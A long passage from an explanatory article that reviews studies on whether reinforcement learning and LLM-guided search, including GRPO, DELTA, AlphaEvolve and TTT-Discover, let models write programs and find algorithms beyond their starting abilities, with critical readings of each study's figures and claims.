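Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ programs for one task, and the tests give program $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

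The result, called the advantage, decides how the parameters change:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes program $y_i$ more probable as an answer to task $x$. Next-token prediction would change the parameters in the same direction if $y_i$ were in its training data. So the model in effect imitates its own passing programs and becomes less likely to write its failing ones.

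Suppose a model writes 16 programs for the sum task and four pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets a weight of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one program passes, its weight is 3.87.

If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore teach the model nothing. Problems that it always solves teach it nothing either. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

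$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

A group of 16 attempts has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one success if the model succeeds one time in ten, but only a 1.6 percent chance if it succeeds one time in a thousand. At one in a million, the model would need about 62,500 groups for each success.

### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues tested the practical effect of this dependence on early successes by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, to see which problems each model could solve at all. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models usually caught up and often overtook them.

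Two of the comparisons concern code. CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B is a seven-billion-parameter model that received 832 reinforcement learning updates on about 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B is twice the size and was the strongest open coding model of its kind at the time. The researchers tested both on 279 LiveCodeBench contest problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. They also tested the smaller model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short problems with extra tests. The results followed the same pattern as in mathematics.

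CodeR1 started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, and DeepCoder started from one trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Neither starting model was a pure imitator of human text, so the experiments measure what one more stage of training adds.

Yue and colleagues list which problems each model could solve in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23 and CodeR1 solved 20, with 19 in common. So after training, the model solved one new problem and no longer solved four others. These five differences are too few to show that training narrowed the model's range, since five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 38 percent of the time. But they do show that CodeR1 solved very little in this set that the starting model could not.

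The mathematics results are more detailed. Here Yue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others of the same kind:

| GRPO updates | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

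Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 updates, with almost no loss in the range of problems the model could solve. The next 300 updates look a good deal like overfitting. The model's score rose by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and its score with 256 attempts per problem fell by more than 4 points.

Yue and colleagues write that the base models consistently win when k is large, but their results don't fully support this. They also compared six reinforcement learning methods, and the GRPO entry has the same scores as the 150-update row above. At 256 attempts, three of the six methods scored slightly higher than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The differences are around a point or less, so the safest reading is that moderate training left the range about the same.

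Part of the narrowing occurs because the trained model concentrates on fewer kinds of answer. When the researchers raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it recovered some of the loss but not all.

They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. On two competition problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most probable answers, which suggests they were not new. Two problems are weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning, although the lists of solved problems support the same conclusion.

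*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theoretical argument. If a model gives a program zero probability, it never writes that program, so the program never earns a reward and training never makes it more likely. But a language model gives every string some probability, however small, so strictly speaking the argument rules out no programs. It is interesting only as a claim about programs too rare to turn up during training.

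The argument treats each program's probability separately, but an update changes parameters that all programs share. Even then, practice on easy problems can therefore make a hard one solvable. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Twenty-nine word problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) found 29 school-level word problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. This seems at first to settle the question in the sceptics' favour.

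But the researchers had chosen these problems because the untrained model failed each one in a single attempt at a temperature near zero. With ordinary sampling, it solved them 23.5 percent of the time on average, so they were not far beyond its ability. The result shows that this training made the model more reliable. It couldn't have shown a new ability, because a sample chosen this way would include few problems that require one.

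Du and colleagues tracked how the internal activity of another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, changed over 13 stages of training. The largest changes were in a few features linked to formatting, such as the start of a new step or the edges of a formula. After brief training, the share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. When the researchers instead strengthened those features directly in the untrained model, the share rose to 19.2 percent.

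So most of the early improvement came from formatting answers so the grader could read them. The same could easily happen with code, where a correct function with the wrong name fails every test.

After another 2,000 training updates, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They did not repeat the 64-attempt test for this gain, so it is unclear whether it includes problems the model could not have solved before.

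### From no successes to all of them

The best-known evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model on a wide mix of tasks for much longer than was usual. They reported that it learned to solve problems that its starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The clearest cases were puzzles with letters arranged on a grid. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues object that such a large and varied training set makes it hard to tell why a model improved or whether it discovered anything.

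DELTA is a set of programming problems built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model programs it could not write before. Its central part is based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored squares. A factory has only two kinds of part. A puller removes the square at the front of the tape and sends the robot one way or another depending on that square's color, and a painter adds a square at the back. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories. Solutions to the original game had survived only as images on old websites, so no model could have read programs in this language.

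In one family of problems, called HAS, the task is to build a factory that accepts a robot if its tape contains a certain run of colors, such as blue, red, red, red. Sun and colleagues generated 742 of these problems for training and 100 for testing. Their starting model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

GRPO with a reward only for passing every test made no progress, as expected when every program in a group fails. The researchers then tried partial credit, in which the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. This gave the model something to learn from, but it stopped improving after about 100 updates and still wrote almost no complete solutions. Partial credit may have stalled because a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer, without checking for any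 colors.

Starting with partial credit and then switching to the strict reward worked. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of the model's programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and by the end of training the model solved all 100 test problems. Sun and colleagues call this sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking", a term researchers had earlier used for networks that memorize their training data and only much later begin to generalize. They saw the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family.

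The paper shows a failed answer from the starting model and an answer from the trained model, both for the run blue, red, red, red. The starting model already had the right plan, which was to keep track of how much of the run it had seen so far. But its program rejected a robot at the first square that didn't fit, so it would turn away a tape with two blues followed by three reds, even though the model's own explanation listed that tape as one to accept. The program also left out the required labels for the parts. The trained model's program handled mismatches properly, treating a second blue as a possible new start of the run.

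This method is the standard textbook way to find a string inside a longer one. Reinforcement learning taught the model to implement it correctly in a language it had never seen, so the model can now write programs that it could not write before. This does not show that the model invented an algorithm, and the plan in the failed answer suggests that the central idea came from its earlier training.

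The original model may also not have failed completely. It had no successes in 12,800 attempts, but a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would get that result 28 percent of the time. The model wrote 768 programs for each update, or about 346,000 during the plateau, and at that rate about 35 of them would pass. A determined sceptic could say that training found and amplified successes the model could already produce. However, the run with the strict reward alone began from the same model and never improved substantially.

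Training on easier families of problems first can also get the model past the first obstacle. When Sun and colleagues started the model on problems about matching patterns of colors, it went on to master HAS. When they started it on problems in which the colors stand for binary numbers and the factory has to compare them with a threshold, it made little progress on HAS, although these problems were about as difficult as the pattern-matching ones. Practice seems to have helped only when the easier task shared its structure with the harder one.

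### Where the training failed

On a harder family of problems called PREPEND, the model never wrote a complete solution during training, even with partial credit. The task is to put certain colors at the beginning of the tape, using a machine that can only add to the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker at the end, followed by the new colors. The machine then moves the original colors from the front to the end one by one until the marker reaches the front, and removes the marker. None of the simpler problems require this trick. The model learned to pass a few more individual tests, then leveled off.

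Sun and colleagues looked at the same limit in another part of DELTA, where the model has to write a Python program that predicts the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the four-billion-parameter model on 6,000 simple problems of six kinds, with rotating walls, moving walls, gravity and so on. After about 200 updates, its success rate on them jumped from near zero to about 70 percent. They then tested it on three kinds of change:

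| Change from the training problems | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| None | 70–85% |
| Somewhat harder versions | 50–75% |
| Medium versions | 15–50% |
| Hard versions | Under 10% |
| Two features combined, such as moving walls and gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly | Near zero |

The results on combinations are the most encouraging, because the model solved almost none of them before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is well suited to combining skills because joining two pieces of code often requires no new idea.

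They interpret the failure on repeating paths as an inability to find a qualitatively new kind of solution. That may be right, but a fully correct simulator would get the repeating paths right too. The model's programs could also have worked well enough for ordinary collisions and failed on unusual ones. The test also asked for positions in a different format, which makes the cause harder to identify.

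### Worked solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues propose a different remedy for problems on which every attempt fails. They give a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A stronger model then writes solutions to a few of these, between 20 and 43 per round, and the weaker model imitates them. Next, they train the weaker model with reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen so that enough attempts succeed. They repeat the cycle three times.

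In tests on five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the new method raised the average score on competition mathematics with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, the new method turned 226 into successes. But the total number of failures fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before.

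This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than the title suggests, because the method also trains models to imitate a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues don't report how well their models would have done if trained on the worked solutions alone.

There are also reasons to be cautious about their figures. Two of the three test sets come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. For one model, one table gives 63.9 percent on MATH500 as the score with one attempt, while another gives it as the score with two. The scores for 256 attempts are consistent.

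An overlooked result supports the optimists more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no teacher, raised the 256-attempt score of Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, on all three test sets, in one case from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, but it lowered all three scores for Llama 3.1. Its effect on the range of problems a model can solve apparently depends a good deal on the model.

### Why the studies disagree

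Much of the conflict disappears when the experiments are side by side:

| Study | Problems | Help beyond a pass-or-fail reward | Result with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mixed contest code and mathematics | None | About the same or narrower |
| Du and colleagues | Word problems that the model had just missed | None | Untrained model solves all 29 |
| Sun and colleagues | One family in an invented language | Partial credit first | From 0 to 100% |
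| Cai and colleagues | Competition mathematics | A few worked solutions | Up 9.8 points |

Given enough attempts, the base model could already solve most of the problems that Yue and colleagues used, so training had little room to improve the model and plenty of room to make it worse. They also gave no reward for partial progress on a problem. DELTA was designed to create the opposite conditions. Its hundreds of problems all required a single skill that the model lacked, and it rewarded the model for getting closer to a solution. Sun and colleagues note that in a large mixture of problems, a model rarely meets the same hard kind often enough to have such a breakthrough.

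DELTA therefore refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond what its starting model could do in a realistic number of attempts, but not the more modest claim that the usual kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues mostly limit their claims to "current" methods. DELTA also didn't measure what the model may have forgotten during hundreds of updates on colored tapes. All these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are a poor guide to what much larger training runs achieve.

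The dispute also depends on how much one success in 256 attempts shows, since it could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the answers to the problems that models solved least often. Guessing explains little of their result, because 24 of the 25 such school-level problems that the base model got right had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did five of six from the AIME.

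A model can't pass a hundred coding tests by guessing, but a wrong program can pass if the tests are weak. Of the AlphaCode programs that passed HumanEval's tests, 30 percent turned out to be wrong. A model that writes more varied programs has more chances to produce a wrong one that passes. This could inflate the untrained models' scores at large k, though the extra tests in HumanEval+ should reduce the effect.

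If the success is genuine, its value depends on whether the user has a verifier. Training mainly saves computation for a user with good tests, but when there are no such tests, a model that succeeds on the first attempt can do something the untrained one can't, regardless of the pass@k curves.

### What self-play did for Go

Outside language models, reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting point. DeepMind's Go programs are the standard example, and they also show what imitation contributes.

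AlphaGo began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from strong players' games until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and came to beat the original imitator in more than 80 percent of games. Combined with a search through possible continuations, it defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

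AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), it started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

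AlphaGo Zero still used some imitation. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which gave a better choice than the network alone. The network then learned to reproduce that choice. It was therefore learning from a search slightly stronger than itself, and the search improved whenever the network did.

Self-play in Go had two advantages that programming lacks. One side wins every game of Go, so even two very weak players produce a winner to learn from, whereas a very weak programming model fails all 16 of its attempts at a problem and has no success to learn from. Go also offers at most 361 moves at a time, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Yue and colleagues think this larger number of choices is why language models need pretraining, which steers them toward sensible text. They also think it is why reinforcement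 learning then has trouble finding output unlike what the pretrained model already writes, since most departures from it produce nonsense and earn no reward.

### Sorting without human examples

AlphaDev shows that a system can learn to write at least some programs without imitating programmers. In *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned programming into a single-player game. Each move adds one instruction in assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs almost directly. A program earns points for sorting its test inputs correctly, with partial credit for putting some items in the right place, and for being short or fast.

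AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three items that has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version it was compared with. Its routine for five items has 42 instructions rather than 46, and its routine for four has 28, the same as the human version. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines. The researchers measured speedups of up to 70 percent on lists of five items, but only about 1.7 percent on lists of more than 250,000.

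AlphaDev's code is better than the human code it was compared with, and the limits on imitators don't apply, because AlphaDev had no code to imitate. But its programs are only a few dozen instructions long, and people chose the task, the permitted instructions and how the programs were scored. AlphaDev also cannot read a request, so nobody could ask it to repair a website.

### Models that set their own problems

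More recent work tries to bring self-play to language models by letting them invent their own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study by Yue and colleagues, had a single model both set and solve the exercises. As setter, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of the three and has to supply the third, either by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples.

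The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, which the interpreter can check. The setter earns more for harder problems, but nothing for those the solver always or never solves. If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the setter's reward is 0.875. This keeps the problems in the range where a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, which Cai and colleagues search for with 256 attempts per problem.

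The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on three sets of programming problems from 56.6 to 61.6 percent. On one of those sets, LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 19.9 to 31.7 percent. The model's average on mathematics, which the method did not train it on, rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent.

The "zero" in the title means that this last stage used no human-written exercises. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started without human data, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human code, and it solved about 80 percent of HumanEval+ before self-play began. The scores come from single attempts, so they don't show whether self-play taught the model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

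Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to whole software projects in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One copy of the model breaks a working project and supplies tests that expose the damage, and another copy tries to repair it. This training requires no human descriptions of bugs. It raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better throughout training than a version trained on issues collected from people.

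That last comparison suggests that invented bugs can be better practice than real ones. But people wrote every project that the model broke, and a repair succeeds when it restores what they had written. Such training can make a model much better at fixing human software, but it does little to reward finding designs that the software's authors missed. To encourage that, the score has to reward results better than the existing ones, as AlphaDev's did. Some newer systems keep training with such a score while they work on a single open problem.

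## Has search guided by language models found algorithms better than any known?

Since 2023, several systems that combine a language model with search have beaten the best published results on open problems in mathematics and computing. Most use evolutionary search, which repeatedly rewrites programs and selects among the results. The model usually stays fixed, and only the programs in its prompt change.

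### One turn of the loop

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of five steps:

1. A person supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent program from its archive of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
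3. A language model proposes changes. It usually names a passage of code to remove and writes a passage to replace it.
4. The system applies the changes and scores the new program. Easy tests come first, so that broken programs cost little.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and the system returns to step 2.

If the system always chose its best program as the parent, it could spend the whole run refining one idea. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, even when another kind scores higher. The other divides the archive into populations that develop mostly independently.

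The loop can reach programs that a single sample almost never would. Suppose the best program for a task differs from the starting program by ten improvements, and the model has a 1 percent chance of making the next one in any rewrite. The chance that a single sample includes all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A loop that keeps each improvement once it appears needs about 100 tries for each, or about 1,000 in total.

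If a model has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of writing a given program in one draw, best-of-k with a million draws would raise that chance only to 10⁻¹⁴. A search loop avoids this limit because each improvement changes the prompt, which changes what the model is likely to write next.

However, every step has to raise the score. In the sum task, one route to the formula is to pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. A program that adds up these pairs does at least as many additions as the plain loop, so it scores no higher on speed. The search may discard it before the model generates a program that uses the fact that every pair adds up to N + 1 to replace all the additions with one multiplication.

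If two changes help only when they occur together, the model has to make both in one rewrite, and the probability of that is one in 10,000. If all ten help only together, the probability is again 10⁻²⁰. A varied archive reduces this problem somewhat, because a program that isn't the best overall may survive long enough to lead to a better one. The method still works best on problems with a graded score, such as a running time or the size of a construction, and it has little to guide it when every attempt fails.

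### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The method comes from FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using a small model trained only on code. It found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large a structure can get while avoiding some pattern. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used millions of samples from the model, and larger models did not improve its results.

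AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and improves when the underlying model does. The 2025 experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) called the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected, and said it would be good to understand how it happened.

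DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. The goal in each problem is to find an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, that beats all known ones by some measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75 percent of the problems and found a better one on about 20 percent. In many of the matches, the known object may already be the best possible.

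These are improvements in sense 5 of the table, since they beat every published solution, and anyone can check them. Most are small. The kissing number problem, for example, is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593. Mathematicians have proved that the answer is at most 868, so by Davis's calculation the new result narrowed the range of possible values by 0.36 percent.

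Davis, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, thought the two human papers that had reached 592 were more interesting. One studied geometric symmetries and the other extended a general optimization method, and he judged both more likely to lead to further results. He also pointed out that DeepMind described only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, not the 37 or more where it didn't. Without the full list, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the system fails on.

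For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the object, rather than the object itself. Each program got a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best object that any earlier program had found. Early programs made large gains from random starting points, while later ones specialized in fine adjustments. A chain of search programs therefore produced the record-breaking object, and those programs may not be good for anything else.

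Other groups have since used the method on their own problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), one group used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to approximate the shortest route for a travelling salesman. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones that have as many ones as possible but avoid certain smaller patterns. That group chose the method because it had worked especially well for finding complex constructions.

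Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which mattered. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, which is much like best-of-k. Both this version and one with no background information in the prompt did worse than the full system on kissing numbers and matrix multiplication for the same amount of computation.

In three further tests, on matrix multiplication alone, the researchers used only a small model, evolved one function instead of the whole file, or stopped the model from revising its own instructions. Each change also worsened the results. The curves average three runs each and cover two families of problems, so they are better evidence for the general design than for any exact ranking of its parts.

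### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

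Methods of this kind share a general form, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes as

$$AB=\sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Each $L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix, and each $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of the second. Each term multiplies these two sums together once, and $P_s$ gives the weight of their product in each entry of the answer. The number of multiplications is therefore $r$, the number of terms.

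This form turns the search for an algorithm into a search for numbers. There are 48 terms with 48 weights each, so 2,304 weights have to be found. They must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each way of choosing an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry from the answer. A computer can check these equations exactly, and if they all hold, the method is proven to work for every pair of matrices.

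DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve greatly improved the program over 15 successive changes. It made the starting weights smaller, added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and penalized weights far from whole numbers or halves. The evaluation function rounded the weights to those values, so a solution had to be exact.

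The language model wrote a better optimizer, which found the 48-multiplication method. Noise of this kind and penalties on unwanted values are familiar tools in machine learning, but the combination improved the best known multiplication counts for 14 sizes of matrix, for example from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix. For two 3×3 matrices it only matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

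### The dispute over who was first

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication method as the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years "in this setting." Critics soon pointed out that older methods use as few multiplications or fewer. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra program Maple, explains one that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, a year before Strassen. It uses the identity

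$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)-a_1a_2-b_1b_2$$

With $a_1=2$, $a_2=3$, $b_1=5$ and $b_2=7$, the left side is 10 + 21 and the right side is 72 − 6 − 35, and both equal 31. The right side has three multiplications instead of two. But $a_1a_2$ involves only the first matrix, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it for every column of the second. Similarly, it can calculate $b_1b_2$ once and reuse it for every row of the first. For two 4×4 matrices, this takes 8 multiplications within the first matrix, 8 within the second and 32 between them, or 48 in all.

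The identity holds only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding the right side gives $b_2a_2$, while the left side has $a_2b_2$. These are equal for ordinary or complex numbers but usually differ for matrices, so Winograd's method fails when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix.

That restriction matters because such methods handle large matrices by splitting them into blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 matrix of blocks, each block can be split the same way, and so on for five levels. The new method then takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the ordinary one. Winograd's trick can save multiplications only at the last level, where the entries are numbers.

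In 1970, Abraham Waksman found a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices with 46 multiplications, and *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the need to divide by 2. Its method multiplies an $l \times n$ matrix by an $n \times m$ one with $n(lm+l+m-1)/2$ multiplications when $n$ is even, which is 46 when every dimension is 4. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor, trained by reinforcement learning, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, with $1 + 1 = 0$.

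| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Restriction | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Order must not matter | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | None | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Order must not matter, and division by 2 | No |
| *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, 2019 | 46 | Order must not matter | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
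| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |

So the claim is defensible for methods that work on blocks, and a footnote in the AlphaEvolve paper mentions the older methods and their limitation. But the claim is misleading for anyone who only wants to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, because Waksman's 1970 method needs fewer multiplications. Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), repeats the comparison with Strassen but leaves out the footnote.

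Igor Kaporin's work on the same equations, published in November 2024, is a more serious challenge to AlphaEvolve's priority. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, credit AlphaEvolve with the 48-multiplication method but note that Kaporin had announced a similar result. Epoch AI names AlphaEvolve as the first. AlphaEvolve doesn't seem to have copied Kaporin's solution. Later work showed that his requires complex numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve's has an equivalent that uses only ordinary fractions.

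The same equivalent answers one of Davis's objections. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he calculated that AlphaEvolve's method could need up to 144 of them for matrices of ordinary numbers. The version with fractions, which Dumas and colleagues published in June 2025, the month of his comments, needs 48. In 2026 they improved AlphaEvolve's algorithm further with a variant that loses less precision to rounding. They believe it is the most accurate known method among those that beat the ordinary one on very large matrices.

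The new method still has little practical value. According to MaplePrimes, AlphaEvolve's original version uses 1,264 additions and Strassen's uses 318, which careful arrangement reduces to 132. If an addition takes as long as a multiplication, Strassen's method with 132 additions needs about $5N^{2.807}$ operations for matrices with $N$ rows. The most efficient version of the new method that Dumas and colleagues mention needs about $7N^{2.792}$. By this count, the new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about seven billion rows.

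Mathematicians also know methods in which the number of operations grows much more slowly with matrix size, roughly as $N^{2.37}$, but these are too cumbersome to use. Maple mostly relies on the ordinary method, because using memory efficiently matters more than reducing the number of multiplications. Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers as an unsolved problem and rates it "moderately interesting."

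### Training on a single problem

In AlphaEvolve, a successful program can improve the next prompt, but the model's weights don't change. TTT-Discover also trains the model, using reinforcement learning on the single problem it is trying to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to gpt-oss-120b, the open model that had reached a gold-medal score in the informatics olympiad. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts and the system trains it on the results, for 25,600 attempts in all. One run costs about $500.

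Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best program counts. TTT-Discover therefore gives program $i$ in a group of $G$ a weight that grows exponentially with its score $R_i$:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}e^{\beta R_j}}$$

Training makes programs with a weight above 1 more probable and the rest less probable, apart from the effect of a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If four programs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, GRPO would encourage the top two. With β = 3, the best program has a weight of 3.80 and the other three have a combined weight of 0.20, so training encourages only the best. A very large β makes training unstable early on, and the system adjusts β during training.

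TTT-Discover also reuses earlier programs as starting points. It rates each one by the best result it has led to, rather than the average, and adds a bonus for programs it has rarely tried.

One of the test problems is Erdős's minimum overlap problem. It involves dividing the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, subtracting each number in the second group from each number in the first, and counting how often the most common difference occurs. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results. The goal is to find how small the highest count can be, as a share of n, when n is very large. The two autocorrelation inequalities in the table concern how evenly a function can spread out when combined with a copy of itself.

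| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100, in microseconds | 1,371 | – | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

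The last three columns all use gpt-oss-120b and the same number of attempts. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human record, but the total improvement over the human record is about one part in 7,500. TTT-Discover's solution is a function with 600 steps, while AlphaEvolve's has 95 and the best human one has 51. A function with more steps can follow the ideal shape more closely, so part of the progress may come from extra computation rather than a better idea.

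The last row gives stronger evidence that the method does something sampling can't. TriMul is a competition to write a fast program for a calculation used heavily by AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures. The best of 25,600 independent attempts took almost four times as long to run as the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's program beat that entry by 15 percent. On an older processor, the A100, TTT-Discover's program took less than half as long as the best human program, although training used only speeds measured on the H100.

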